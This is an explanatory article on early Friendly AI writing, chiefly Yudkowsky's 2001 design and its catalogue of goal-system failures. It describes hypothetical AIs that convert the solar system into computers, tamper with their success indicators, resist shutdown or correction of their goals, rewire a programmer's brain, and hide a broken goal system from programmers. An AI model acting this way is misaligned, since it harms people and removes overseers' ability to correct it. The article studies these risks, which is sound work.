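# Goal-system failures in early Friendly AI writing, and the dispute over "tiny molecular smiley faces"

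## What Friendly AI meant in 2001 and how its goal systems were supposed to work

Friendly AI means an artificial intelligence that benefits humans and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) proposed a design for such a machine and catalogued the ways its goals could go wrong. CFAI is an early work on what researchers now call AI alignment, the problem of getting a capable machine to pursue what people actually want. From about 2003, Yudkowsky debated these issues with Bill Hibbard, who proposed to train superintelligent machines on human happiness.

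Yudkowsky used "Friendly", always with a capital F, for actions that a person would roughly call friendly, whatever machinery inside the AI produced them. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute's short introduction, contrasts Friendly AI with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. Yudkowsky usually summarised the idea as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he warned that the phrase would make sense to people and not to a young AI. In his working model, which centred on individual choice, a Friendly AI would avoid doing to people what they do not want, try to prevent such things when it saw them happening, and otherwise try to grant people's requests.

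### The Singularity Institute and its mailing lists

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The non-profit has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013. Its stated purpose on its tax forms was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the founders meant to build such an AI as well as write about it. Yudkowsky had already said in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) that he intended to spend his life bringing about the future he described there. He used "Singularity" to mean the point at which technology produces an intelligence greater than the human one.

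People argued about these ideas mostly by email. Many of them met on the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler among its notable members. In February 2000 a narrower list, SL4, split off from it. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling ideas about the future are. One early member recalls in a memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, that a main topic was whether a machine with general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and the memoirist came to agree. The list had moderators, and in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list,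 not a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics.

CFAI began as a section of an older document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Yudkowsky (2001) announced an "open commentary" draft in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* on 18 April 2001, after eight months of work. The draft was 740 kilobytes, more than twice the size of the rest of the parent document. In a notice for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, Yudkowsky called it the first specific proposal for a design that would produce a benevolent AI. Version 1.0, at 909 kilobytes, followed on 15 June with the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a set of recommendations to AI developers. Hibbard criticized those guidelines in his *SIAI critique*, which he posted to SL4 and one other list.

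### What the design had to withstand

Yudkowsky had in mind a *seed AI*, a program that understands its own code, improves it, and then uses the improved version to improve itself again. No seed AI existed in 2001. The nearest precedent he could name was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat in which rules of thumb written as code could rewrite other such rules. He thought it was far from a true seed AI and lacked general intelligence.

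Yudkowsky expected a true seed AI to run through this loop quickly, in a "hard takeoff" that might carry it to superintelligence within weeks or hours. That expectation ruled out many kinds of safeguard. A safeguard that works only while the AI isn't smart enough to see past it will fail as the AI gets smarter, and so will one that depends on the AI holding a false belief. Designers couldn't rely on force either. Yudkowsky asked them to assume that nobody could constrain the AI against its will or shut down a bad first version, and that the AI might command advanced nanotechnology, in which case it wouldn't need to trade or cooperate with humans to survive.

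Yudkowsky called these assumptions "conservative" in the engineer's sense. A person forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is conservative to assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer building it is conservative to assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. An AI that stays Friendly with nanotechnology at its disposal will probably stay Friendly when controlling a city's traffic lights, but the reverse does not follow. Yudkowsky also estimated that a traffic controller would affect a few million lives and a superintelligence billions, so by a strict calculation a 0.1% chance of the superintelligence deserves as much attention as a certainty of the traffic controller. He did not consider this arithmetic a complete guide, but he thought it made a valid point about which cases to prepare for.

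Yudkowsky considered a fast takeoff both the cautious assumption and the most likely course of events. *Making HAL Your Pal*, a press article of April 2001, quotes him as saying that he "wouldn't be surprised if tomorrow was the Final Dawn". A reader who expects slow progress may still want a design that would survive fast progress, though this makes the design problem harder. Yudkowsky conceded that an engineer can always keep adding assumptions until no solution remains.

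The assumption that the programmers themselves would make fundamental philosophical mistakes also shaped all of CFAI. If they do, they cannot write a perfect list of rules, and the AI needs some way to recover from a bad one. Yudkowsky therefore separated three problems: getting a particular decision right (*content*), being able to learn what is right (*acquisition*), and being disposed to learn it at all (*structure*). He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, and most of CFAI is about it.

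### Supergoals, subgoals and desirability

A thermostat steers a room towards 73 degrees by turning on the heating at 72 and the cooling at 74. A mind, as CFAI describes it, steers by modelling the world as it is and as it should be, then choosing the action whose predicted result comes closest to the world it wants. Its actions therefore depend on its beliefs as much as on its goals. Yudkowsky's example is a mind that wants a wet sponge. If it believes that water wets sponges, it will put the sponge in water, and if it believes that fire wets them, it will set the sponge alight.

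A *supergoal* is a state of the world that the AI values for its own sake. A *subgoal* is a state that it values only because it predicts that state will lead to something else it values. People open the car door to get into the car, get into the car to drive to work, and drive to work to earn money. In such a chain, a goal is a *child goal* of the one it serves and a *parent goal* of the one that serves it. In chess, winning is the supergoal, and a rook has value only because it contributes to a win.

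*Desirability* is the quantity that runs through this network. Yudkowsky gave the rule in words, and it goes easily into symbols. Let Fᵢ(w) be the degree to which a world-state w fulfils supergoal number i, and let dᵢ be the weight of that supergoal. Then the desirability of the world-state is

D(w) = d₁F₁(w) + d₂F₂(w) + … + dₙFₙ(w)

and the desirability of an action a is the average over all the world-states that might result, each weighted by its probability:

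D(a) = Σ P(w | a) · D(w)

The AI takes whichever action scores highest. Readers who know decision theory will recognise the maximisation of expected utility under another name.

CFAI contains one worked example of how value passes down a chain. An AI must choose between doing A and not doing A. A leads to various things it values, among them a goal B, and comes out at 23.75. Not doing A comes out at 8.94, so the AI chooses A. The advantage of A over its absence is 23.75 − 8.94 = 14.81, which Yudkowsky calls its *total desirability*, and this is the figure that A's own child goals inherit. Suppose now that A requires other steps first, and that some event E has an 83% chance of bringing A about. E then becomes a child goal of A, worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. (The sum takes for granted that A would not happen without E. If A had some chance of happening anyway, E would be worth less.)

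Then the AI learns something that reduces the desirability of B to 10. The loss runs down the chain:

| | Before | After B loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability of A | 23.75 | 19.00 |
| Desirability of not doing A | 8.94 | 8.94 |
| Total desirability of A | 14.81 | 10.06 |
| Desirability of E | 12.29 | 8.35 |

A's value has fallen by 4.75 and E's by 83% of that, without anyone telling the AI to care less about E. If A had fallen below 8.94, the AI would have stopped choosing A, and E would have served no purpose. On this account, subgoals should change as readily as the facts do, while the supergoals stay fixed.

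The formula does not include subgoals. It ties each decision directly to the supergoals, and an AI with unlimited computing power could work that way, predicting the full consequences of every possible action. Real machines cannot, so Yudkowsky treated subgoals as stored intermediate results that save the AI from reasoning everything out afresh. He intended the formula as a standard. A seed AI inspecting its own untidy goal system should regard that system as an approximation to the formula, and should treat departures as malfunctions to repair. He was emphatic that the formula was not a recipe for a mind. He held that any form of thinking simple enough to formalise was too simple to contribute much to intelligence, and he doubted that tracking desirability to nineteen decimal places would make an AI smarter.

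### Why Friendliness is the only supergoal

The formula allows for any number of supergoals, but Yudkowsky's design has only one, Friendliness. Everything else the AI does has value only as a means to that goal. Self-improvement, for example, is worth pursuing as long as the AI predicts that improving itself will make it more effective and so let it do more good. Yudkowsky called this a *cleanly causal goal system*. It contains only supergoals, beliefs and decisions, because a subgoal is just a belief that one event leads to another. He coined the term "leads-to-supergoal-ness" for desirability in such a system.

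Value usually passes from link to link in such a system, but it shouldn't always. For example, most plane journeys in a small country may end abroad, but a journey on the domestic shuttle never does. An AI with the goal of leaving the country should therefore place no value on boarding the shuttle, even though boarding it always leads to a plane journey.

Yudkowsky insisted that Friendliness "does not overrule other goals" because overruling implies a contest, and in the single-supergoal design no other goal competes with Friendliness. If an AI instead had two supergoals, Friendliness with a weight of 100 and self-improvement with a weight of 1, a large enough gain in self-improvement would outweigh any fixed loss of Friendliness, because the formula adds the terms together. When Friendliness is the only supergoal, self-improvement has no value of its own, so a plan for self-improvement that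 harms people has no desirability to begin with.

Yudkowsky proposed building an AI with no selfish desires to suppress. Readers who picture a person holding such desires back would find this hard to believe, and he spent much of CFAI addressing that picture. He argued that humans put themselves at the centre of their goals because natural selection rewarded ancestors who did. In his view, intelligence alone would not make an AI selfish, so a designer would have to add selfishness on purpose. He also thought it would be hopeless to keep a selfish mind enslaved, especially if it could rewrite itself.

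The rule also applied to the programmers. Suppose they wanted a young AI to work on improving itself instead of helping the few people within reach. Yudkowsky told them to ask why they wanted this and to give the AI that reason, rather than take the shortcut of making self-improvement a supergoal with a higher weight. Their reason is that a more capable Friendly AI would later help far more people. If the AI had that reason, its priorities would follow from the same chain of means and ends as theirs.

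A subgoal can be very persistent, even in an AI that is curious only because curiosity is useful. Yudkowsky used a calculation to answer the worry that such an AI might give up after a few fruitless attempts. The programmers tell the AI, with 98% confidence, that curiosity succeeds about once in a thousand tries and that the benefit is very large. The AI therefore expects nearly every attempt to fail, and each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by only 0.999. Its confidence falls to 97% after 416 failures in a row, to 90% after 1,694, and to 10% after 6,086. This persistence depends on the accuracy of the programmers' estimate. If the true rate were one in a hundred thousand, the AI would probably abandon a sound habit before its first success.

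Yudkowsky contrasted this design with a goal system in which value spreads by association. An AI of that kind that liked loud noises, and had often seen lightning alongside thunder, might grow fond of flashes and switch its monitor on and off, even though this never produced a noise. He claimed that a cleanly causal system could do anything an associative one could and would never be more than 1% slower. He offered this as a challenge to other designers, and no measurement supports it. CFAI describes a design but reports no experiments and no working program, and Yudkowsky admitted to pulling some of its probabilities "out of a hat". The lightning case and the arithmetic show what the design implies, but they don't show that anyone could build it.

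A single supergoal also has a drawback: if every other value derives from Friendliness, a mistake about what Friendliness is, or about what leads to it, affects everything the AI does. Yudkowsky used the term *failure of Friendliness* for a mistake that makes an otherwise Friendly AI do harm, and he marked such cases in his headings with the abbreviation FoF. The main ones are the *subgoal stomp*, in which pursuing a subgoal defeats the goal it was supposed to serve; carrying out an order to the letter against its intent; *wireheading*, in which the AI pursues its internal indicator of success instead of success itself; and errors that the programmers built into the goals from the start.

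## An AI that destroys the solar system to prove the Riemann Hypothesis

In what Yudkowsky called the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and nobody has proved. More computing power would help, so the AI takes apart the planets and everyone on them and rebuilds the matter as *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. This is Yudkowsky's main example of a subgoal stomp, and he wrote that people raised some version of it more often than almost any other failure.

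A Friendly AI would value the proof only because someone had asked for it, and Friendliness includes granting people's requests. Destroying the solar system defeats nearly everything that Friendliness covers and kills the person who wanted the proof. Yudkowsky compared the error to putting on your shoes before your socks, on a larger scale. In his design, a subgoal is only a belief that one event leads to another, so an AI can't coherently decide to pursue a subgoal at the expense of the goal it serves. He saw two obvious ways the destruction could still happen, either because the AI fails to look far enough ahead or because the programmers have made the proof a supergoal.

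### Whether the scenario comes from Marvin Minsky

Later writers often credit the scenario to Minsky. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him in slightly different words. Yudkowsky credited nobody when he described it.

The best evidence that Minsky reasoned this way is a recollection in Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), written some twenty-five years after the conversation. Drexler recalled that in about 1990, when Minsky chaired his doctoral committee, Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. Minsky added that a machine trying to play perfect chess might, as a subgoal, turn everything in the universe into computers. This is the same reasoning as in the Riemann Hypothesis example, applied to a different goal.

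Minsky had published a more general warning earlier, in the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984). He wrote that it is dangerous to leave the choice of means to a servant, whether a person or a program, because the more methods the servant can choose from, the greater the risk that we discover too late that it misinterpreted our goals. He thought the "ultimate risk" would come from goal-seeking programs that make themselves more powerful, since a slight accident of design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. The epilogue does not mention the Riemann Hypothesis or a machine that turns matter into computers, and Drexler's recollection does not show Minsky using the Riemann Hypothesis as the example. Even so, Minsky probably had the central idea about a decade before CFAI.

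### Looking too short a distance ahead

Since no real machine can apply the desirability formula in full, an AI has to work on parts of a plan separately and stop predicting at some point, called its predictive horizon. An AI planning a proof might work out that more hardware would speed up the search without checking whether anyone lived on the matter it planned to use. Even if it looked further ahead, it might not know enough to predict that people would object.

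Yudkowsky proposed to prevent this with *layered mistake detection*. The AI would use quick rules of thumb to invent a plan, because at that stage it has to compare a great many alternatives. Before acting, it would check the whole finished plan for wider consequences. If it had considered a thousand alternatives, checking only the final plan would take about a thousandth as much computation as checking them all.

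His example is an AI deciding whether to drop a refrigerator out of a third-storey window. To avoid killing someone, the AI has to know that heavy objects fall and injure the people they hit, and it needs enough computing power to put those facts together. It also has to recognise that dropping a refrigerator deserves more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. If the AI gives both actions the same tiny horizon, it never gets as far as using its knowledge of gravity or its good intentions.

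People easily recognise dangerous actions. They know that dropping a refrigerator could do irreversible harm before they have looked to see who is on the pavement. Yudkowsky thought an AI could "easily" be far worse at this, because it might use much less computation per thought. By his figures, a human brain has 10¹⁴ synapses running at 200 hertz and produces about one conscious thought per second. The AI he imagined had 32 processors running at 2 gigahertz and produced thousands of simpler thoughts per second. Each human thought would therefore use 2 × 10¹⁶ synaptic signals, about 300 million times the AI's maximum of 64 million processor cycles per thought, though the comparison is crude because a synaptic signal and a processor cycle are different things. He thought a program could probably learn to recognise danger by refining its rules of thumb, as Eurisko did, but admitted that he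 could be wrong.

The scheme has four kinds of check:

- checks for local problems while the AI is inventing a plan
- checks on the finished plan
- a check on whether an action could have large or irreversible effects, and so needs a wide horizon
- a check on whether those effects are bad

For the Riemann case, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could decide how carefully to check a plan by estimating how many grams of matter the plan would affect. The solar system has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so even a crude rule would flag a plan to convert it.

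This rule is weaker than it looks because the AI has to predict how much mass a plan will affect, and an AI that considers only its next step may get this badly wrong. If the next step is to build one small machine that copies itself, the AI will predict an effect of only a few grams. Some of the worst things an AI could do, such as releasing a virus, never involve much matter. Considering a danger after making a plan only partly makes up for ignoring it during planning. Yudkowsky regarded his scheme as a stopgap until the AI had enough general intelligence to avoid stupid mistakes.

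### Small decisions, old subgoals and bad habits

An AI could also do something enormous through decisions that are each too small to attract attention. Yudkowsky called this *autonomic blindness*. In his example, an AI clears bit five throughout its memory without ever deciding to do so. A million small decisions each clear it in one 64-kilobyte block, which adds up to 64 gigabytes. A rule that flags decisions with large effects would flag a single decision to clear all 64 gigabytes, but it wouldn't flag any of these smaller ones. People are mostly immune to this problem because they have a limited number of motor neurons and have to coordinate them to do anything dangerous.

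Programmers could write code that samples small decisions at random and checks whether many of them are doing the same thing. They could also route every real-world action through a single channel where the AI considers it consciously, though this might slow the AI down badly. Yudkowsky preferred an AI that understands its own workings well enough to notice any large action it takes. He guessed that no AI capable of harming even one person would suffer from autonomic blindness, but said this was not the conservative assumption.

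Subgoals can also go out of date. When goal B lost value in the worked example, event E lost value with it. In a real machine that correction takes time, and until it reaches E, the AI will pursue E as if it still had its old value. To avoid this, the AI can trace the whole path from a subgoal up to the supergoal just before it acts. Yudkowsky thought this sensible wherever it took little computing power.

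Yudkowsky (2000) had already worried about a slower version of the problem in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*. He pointed out that a Friendly AI would spend most of its time on tasks like chess, where the best move is the same whether the player is Friendly or hostile. It would therefore learn a great deal about its subgoals and very little about Friendliness, which would remain "crystalline and brittle". He asked readers whether later, superintelligent versions might come to put the subgoals first, and asked them not to propose ad hoc patches, because nobody could think of every patch in advance.

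Yudkowsky himself discusses the matter in CFAI under *habituation*, the worry that an AI that often does X will build up shortcuts for doing X and then do it where it makes no sense. He noticed that people who raised this worry usually chose something like personal survival for X, which humans have separate, evolved reasons to want. So he made up an error that no human would make. For eight weeks, a programmer asks the AI for the time at some point between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "Six-thirteen PM" because it has formed the habit of starting with "six".

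This habit is bad by the AI's own standards because it defeats the purpose of answering. An AI that can foresee such habits will try to prevent them. It can record which subgoal each shortcut serves and discard the shortcut when that subgoal no longer applies. It can predict where it will need to be flexible and avoid forming a habit there. It can also think fast enough to check actions that a person would perform by reflex.

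Yudkowsky made an exception for habits that affect how the AI changes its own goal system. He considered these a real way for an AI to stop being Friendly. Such a habit could damage the standard the AI would have used to recognise the habit as bad. He wanted the AI to make all decisions about changing its goal system consciously, with a very wide predictive horizon.

### Making the proof a supergoal

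In all these cases the AI has the right goal and makes a mistake in pursuing it. The AI can also cause the catastrophe without making a mistake, if the programmers make proving the Riemann Hypothesis its supergoal. Yudkowsky wrote that this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he thought subtler versions were common.

A mathematician's reasons for wanting a proof limit what the mathematician would do to get it. The mathematician needs somebody to report the proof to, and doesn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. A programmer who copies the goal into an AI without those reasons also leaves out the limits.

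Suppose the AI estimates that it has a 99.0% chance of finding a proof with its present computers and a 99.1% chance if it converts the whole solar system into computers. If the proof is its only supergoal, the second plan scores higher, so the AI converts the solar system. Killing everyone does not lower the score, because the score depends only on the chance of finding a proof. Yudkowsky made the same point without numbers. He argued that an AI will pursue the gain from converting everything, even if that gain is extremely small, unless some part of its goals refers to things as they are now.

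The subtler versions came from people who wanted to control AIs. They tended to see any dependence on context as a loophole that would let the AI twist an instruction, so they proposed closing it by making the instruction a supergoal. Yudkowsky thought this would make the problem worse, because making an instruction absolute doesn't help the AI understand what they meant by it and removes the information the AI would have used to decide when to stop.

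### Convergent subgoals and the "basic AI drives"

Computing power is useful for almost any goal, so many other goals could replace the Riemann Hypothesis in this story. Yudkowsky called a subgoal *convergent* if it turns up under many different supergoals without anybody designing it in. The most obvious convergent subgoal is to become more effective. He argued that, strictly, a generic AI's subgoal is for the future to contain an effective agent that shares its goals, whether or not that agent is the AI itself. An agent with the same goals that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do just as well. The AI's own survival is useful only as a simple way to ensure that such an agent exists.

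Convergent subgoals have exceptions. An AI whose supergoal is to shut itself down will not try to survive, and neither will an AI that has achieved a goal which nothing can later undo, because its continued existence no longer serves any purpose. Every action would then score zero, and Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would fall idle, pursue some leftover subgoal or act at random. Proving a theorem may well be a goal of this kind, but the AI in the Riemann case would convert the solar system before it had the proof.

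Yudkowsky welcomed some convergent subgoals. Self-improvement and curiosity are useful to a Friendly AI, so it would adopt them without special instruction, and he expected something similar for a working equivalent of a sense of beauty. The two he listed to avoid were preserving the current supergoals, which would stop the AI from correcting errors in them, and turning human bodies into computronium.

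He insisted that a convergent subgoal has no "magical powers" in any particular AI. A Friendly AI would see that killing people defeats Friendliness and reject the plan like any other bad plan. On this view, we can learn little from convergence about an AI with the right goals, but a lot about one whose goals have gone wrong. This was his main reason for wanting the first superintelligence to be Friendly.

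Seven years later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro devoted a paper to the idea. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that an AI with harmless goals could still do harm. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that will appear in a sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless its designers counteract them. His example was a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being turned off, try to copy itself on to other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He presented the argument at a conference in Memphis on 3 March 2008, and the transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

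The two accounts agree on most points, but one difference concerns an AI's attitude to its own goals. Omohundro expected it to resist any change to its utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome. Yudkowsky wanted to design that tendency out. Omohundro allowed that designers could counteract a drive, so the two views don't quite contradict each other. Omohundro and Yudkowsky seem to have differed over how much work this would take, though neither had an advanced AI to test. Yudkowsky thought that a goal system with the right supergoal would reject harmful subgoals automatically, while Omohundro stressed the careful design needed to prevent harm.

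*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, rejects the whole argument on the grounds that a program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined. A chess program searches through chess moves, and resisting being turned off is not a chess move, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to consider it. This is correct about ordinary chess programs, but it has much less force against a robot that plans physical actions, because the off switch is one of the objects in the robot's world. The post goes on to raise the case of programs with a wider search space. A seed AI is one such program, since it models the world at large and can rewrite its own code.

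### Wireheading as another stomp

Yudkowsky listed wireheading as a subgoal stomp, since an AI's indicator of success is only a means to success. He had met people who thought wireheading inevitable. By his account, they argued that every mind needs something to register that it has achieved a goal, and that this indicator will become the mind's real goal. An AI with a "pleasure counter" that goes up with each success, for example, would decide that its true purpose was to increase the counter, and would then use up whole solar systems to store larger and larger numbers.

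Yudkowsky replied that an indicator of success doesn't have to work like pleasure. In people, pleasure and pain are automatic because evolution produced them long before it produced general intelligence. An AI could do the same job by thinking, without feeling anything. If it slips on a banana peel while crossing a room, it can work out that it ignored a rule of thumb telling it to look at the floor, and give that rule more weight in future.

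He also thought the argument proved too much. If the counter must replace the goal, then the AI's belief about the counter should replace the counter, and the AI would be content to believe it was storing enormous numbers without storing them. This is a good objection to a general law that indicators replace goals. It doesn't help much with a particular machine built to choose whatever raises the counter, because that machine can keep pursuing the counter without replacing it with a belief.

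Yudkowsky's most important reply is that an AI compares futures by how well each one fulfils the supergoals it has now. If it imagines tampering with its counter, it sees a future in which its memory contains a huge number and nobody is better off. A Friendly AI gives that future a low score, however satisfied its later self would be. He wrote that it would think "Uh oh", not "Oh boy!" He gave a similar answer to people who asked whether an AI might find curiosity more interesting than Friendliness and switch to it. They were imagining a mind that pursues what it enjoys, and his design doesn't include enjoyment.

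This answers the claim that every possible mind will wirehead, since one coherent design that doesn't is a counterexample. It doesn't show whether other designs would. If a machine chooses between futures by predicting the counter's reading, tampering with the counter is a success by the machine's own standard.

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had already done something similar, and Yudkowsky quoted Lenat's account of it. Lenat gave each of the program's rules a score for its worth, and one new rule quickly rose almost to the maximum of 999. He was excited until he saw that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards he might add, so he moved a small part of the code to where they couldn't change it. Another rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and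 Eurisko should eliminate them, but by luck that rule was one of the first it eliminated.

Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goal system would work for a young AI but not for a mature one that could rewrite all of itself. He wanted the AI to follow much the same ban because it knew the danger. The programmers would tell it that changes to its goal system were likely to be very harmful, and it would treat any change that referred explicitly to the goal system as risky. If it couldn't predict the result, it would leave the system alone. The ban would loosen as the AI got better at predicting results and became able to improve the system. But this rule would miss a change that damaged the goals without mentioning them, such as the million small changes to memory in the bit-five example.

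Yudkowsky argued that an AI can protect its own goal system without reasoning in a circle, because a goal is distinct from the way it is stored. A man's reasoning is circular if he says he cares about hamburgers because otherwise he would end up with fewer hamburgers. But he can refuse a lobotomy because he values his intelligence without arguing in a circle, even though he uses his frontal lobes to decide. Similarly, an AI can want the numbers in its memory to be accurate because it needs accurate numbers to achieve its goals.

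Yudkowsky dismissed what he called the "rogue subgoal" theory, on which subgoals protect and promote themselves. Suppose an AI gives a subgoal a 90% chance of leading to its parent goal. Changing the stored figure to 100% would make the AI spend more time on that subgoal and less on other things, making the supergoal harder to reach. The AI decides by predicted fulfilment of the supergoal, so it has no reason to make the change. This argument depends on the AI looking far enough ahead to foresee this effect. Eurisko did not predict the results of changing its code, and Yudkowsky attributed its failure to low intelligence.

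### Whether small mistakes would come first

Yudkowsky classed all failures that come from not looking far enough ahead as *non-malicious mistakes*, and considered them some of the least frightening. An AI that makes one still wants to be Friendly, so it will trace the cause and try to prevent similar mistakes. It should also make fewer of them as it becomes more intelligent. He argued that by the time it could convert the solar system, it would be intelligent enough to notice that doing so wasn't Friendly. If it had real power before it had good judgement, it could wait hours or years until its software or hardware had improved.

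He also expected less serious mistakes to appear first. Programmers would see about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that made the AI do harm. They would see several dozen crashes before a mistake that made it stop being Friendly, and several dozen obvious failures of Friendliness before one that nobody noticed. If they had never seen a mistake of the worst kind, he thought they could be fairly confident that none had happened. Similarly, Minsky reportedly found it hard to take such disasters seriously because he expected people to test AI thoroughly before deploying it.

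Yudkowsky had no data behind these figures, and even if they are right, they describe an average. If one mistake in a hundred is harmful and mistakes are independent, there is still an 18% chance that at least one of the first twenty will be harmful. A hard takeoff makes this worse, because programmers might have only hours to see the warning signs from a much more capable AI.

Yudkowsky himself described a case in which the reassurances fail, which he called the "Nightmare Scenario". A young AI that can modify itself makes an innocent error that wipes out its whole goal system, and the programmers don't notice. The error comes after the AI has become clever enough to hide the problem but before it can search its own code for mistakes. The AI then has no goal that would lead it to learn from the error, and more intelligence makes it better at concealment. Yudkowsky didn't estimate how likely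 this was, and he offered no proof that an AI would be able to find its own mistakes before it was able to deceive.

Yudkowsky reversed the scenario again to look for ways to prevent it. Programmers could make the AI smarter so that it made fewer errors, make it harder for one error to destroy everything, and get better at finding mistakes while helping the AI do the same. They could also ask the AI, while it was still Friendly, to help make concealment harder for a later version that was not. One such safeguard is a rule that the AI never hides its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Yudkowsky argued that if a young AI expects its programmers to panic and rewrite it when they see what it is thinking, they are probably right to panic.

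None of this helps if the programmers have made the proof a supergoal. Yudkowsky defined a non-malicious mistake as a failure to achieve the AI's supergoals, so giving it the wrong supergoal doesn't count as one. An AI whose only supergoal is the proof may predict every death correctly and carry on, because its final check looks for consequences that are bad by the standard of its own supergoals, and the deaths aren't bad by that standard. Greater intelligence would only help it get the proof. Programmers might get some warning, for example if a weak version of the AI kept taking processor time that other people needed. But the AI might just as easily look like a hard-working mathematician that made very few errors.

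Making Friendliness the only supergoal closes this gap only if the programmers also describe Friendliness correctly. Suppose the description covers people's health and safety but leaves out their right to refuse help. An AI could then plan to treat everyone by force, run all four kinds of check on the plan, and find nothing wrong with it.

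## An AI that misreads what its programmers meant

Programmers who know exactly what they want from an AI still have to communicate it, usually in words. Yudkowsky wrote four short dialogues about how this can go wrong. Each begins with a programmer giving the order "Love thy mommy and daddy", which the AI thinks means it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. Yudkowsky improves the goal system's design from one dialogue to the next, which changes what the AI does about its mistake.

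### Four versions of one conversation

In the first dialogue, the programmer protests that he meant something else and tells the AI to revise its goals. The AI sees no reason to, because an AI with different goals would make fewer copies of him, which makes the change a bad plan by the only standard it has. He objects that this isn't what he meant by "love". The AI answers "So what?" and sets to work.

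More explanation would not help at this point, since the programmer has already told the AI plainly that it got the order wrong. Rob Bensinger later devoted an essay to genies that understand a wish and don't care. The AI fails because it treats its supergoals as "correct by definition". If making copies is the correct goal by definition, then what the programmer meant has no bearing on what the AI should do. This is the convergent subgoal of preserving one's present supergoals, one of the two that Yudkowsky wanted designers to avoid.

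One obvious repair is to add a higher goal that refers to the programmer's wishes, which Yudkowsky called a "meta-supergoal" patch. In the second dialogue, the AI has this patch and listens to the programmer. It decides that its real supergoal is to maximise his satisfaction with its goal system, and that loving mommy and daddy was only a subgoal of that. It correctly diagnoses its first plan as a subgoal stomp. Then it offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction and to convert galaxies into "satisfied-with-AI brainware". The programmer explains that his satisfaction matters only because of the things he is satisfied with. The AI replies that it can see why he dislikes the plan, but that he will soon be completely satisfied with the plan too.

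The patched AI accepts correction only while that is the best way to satisfy the programmer. His approval was useful as a sign that the AI's goals were right, but once the AI pursues approval for its own sake, it can get more by surgically altering his brain than by behaving well. This resembles wireheading, except that the indicator is in the programmer's head. Yudkowsky's main reply to wireheading was that an AI judges each future by the goals it has now, but that doesn't help here, because rewiring the programmer achieves the AI's present goal.

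For the third dialogue, Yudkowsky rebuilt the system around causal validity semantics, in which the AI asks whether the causes that produced its goals were legitimate. The AI now knows that its goals are supposed to come from what a sane version of the programmer wants. The programmer's words count only because he is usually a good guide to what an idealised person would choose. If he changes his mind, he has probably learned something, but a change of mind that the AI caused by surgery would be worthless as evidence. The AI agrees at once to revise its goals and apologises for having already transformed the Midwest while they were talking.

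This AI responds well to correction but doesn't account for the possibility that it needs any. It acts at full speed on its first interpretation of what its programmers meant. It can rebuild several states during a short conversation, so a person can't count on correcting it in time to protect the people of the Midwest.

In the fourth dialogue, the AI still concludes that it should "probably" turn the universe into copies of the programmer. But it remembers that it has got its goals wrong before, and it weighs a ten-second delay, if its reading is right, against accidentally obliterating the Midwest, if its reading is wrong. It decides to ask the programmer first. He is horrified, and the AI is relieved. It strengthens the rules of thumb that led it to check, and asks what he did mean.

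The comparison is easy to put in symbols. Let p be the chance that the reading is wrong, L the harm from acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of asking. If the programmer will give a reliable answer, the AI should ask whenever

p × L > c

Suppose losing the Midwest is a billion times worse than waiting ten seconds for an answer. An AI that is 99.9999% sure of its reading has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, so its expected loss from not asking is still a thousand times the loss from waiting.

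The first AI could do this calculation and still see no reason to ask. Its goal is to make copies, so it counts the people of the Midwest as raw material and sets L to zero. The calculation gives the AI a reason to ask only if it accepts that its goal might be mistaken and measures the harm by what the right goal might be. External reference semantics, the design behind the fourth dialogue, is meant to make the AI doubt its goal in this way.

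### Absolute rules and practice at being wrong

Two more additions help the fourth AI. The first is the *ethical injunction*, a rule without exceptions for cases where the AI is more likely to break the rule by mistake than for a good reason. One example is the ban on hiding thoughts from the programmers. Yudkowsky took the reasoning from human history. People who decide that the end justifies the means are usually wrong, so feeling justified is poor evidence of being justified. He thought a young AI would have less trouble with self-serving bias but might be stupid or incomplete, so the same caution applied.

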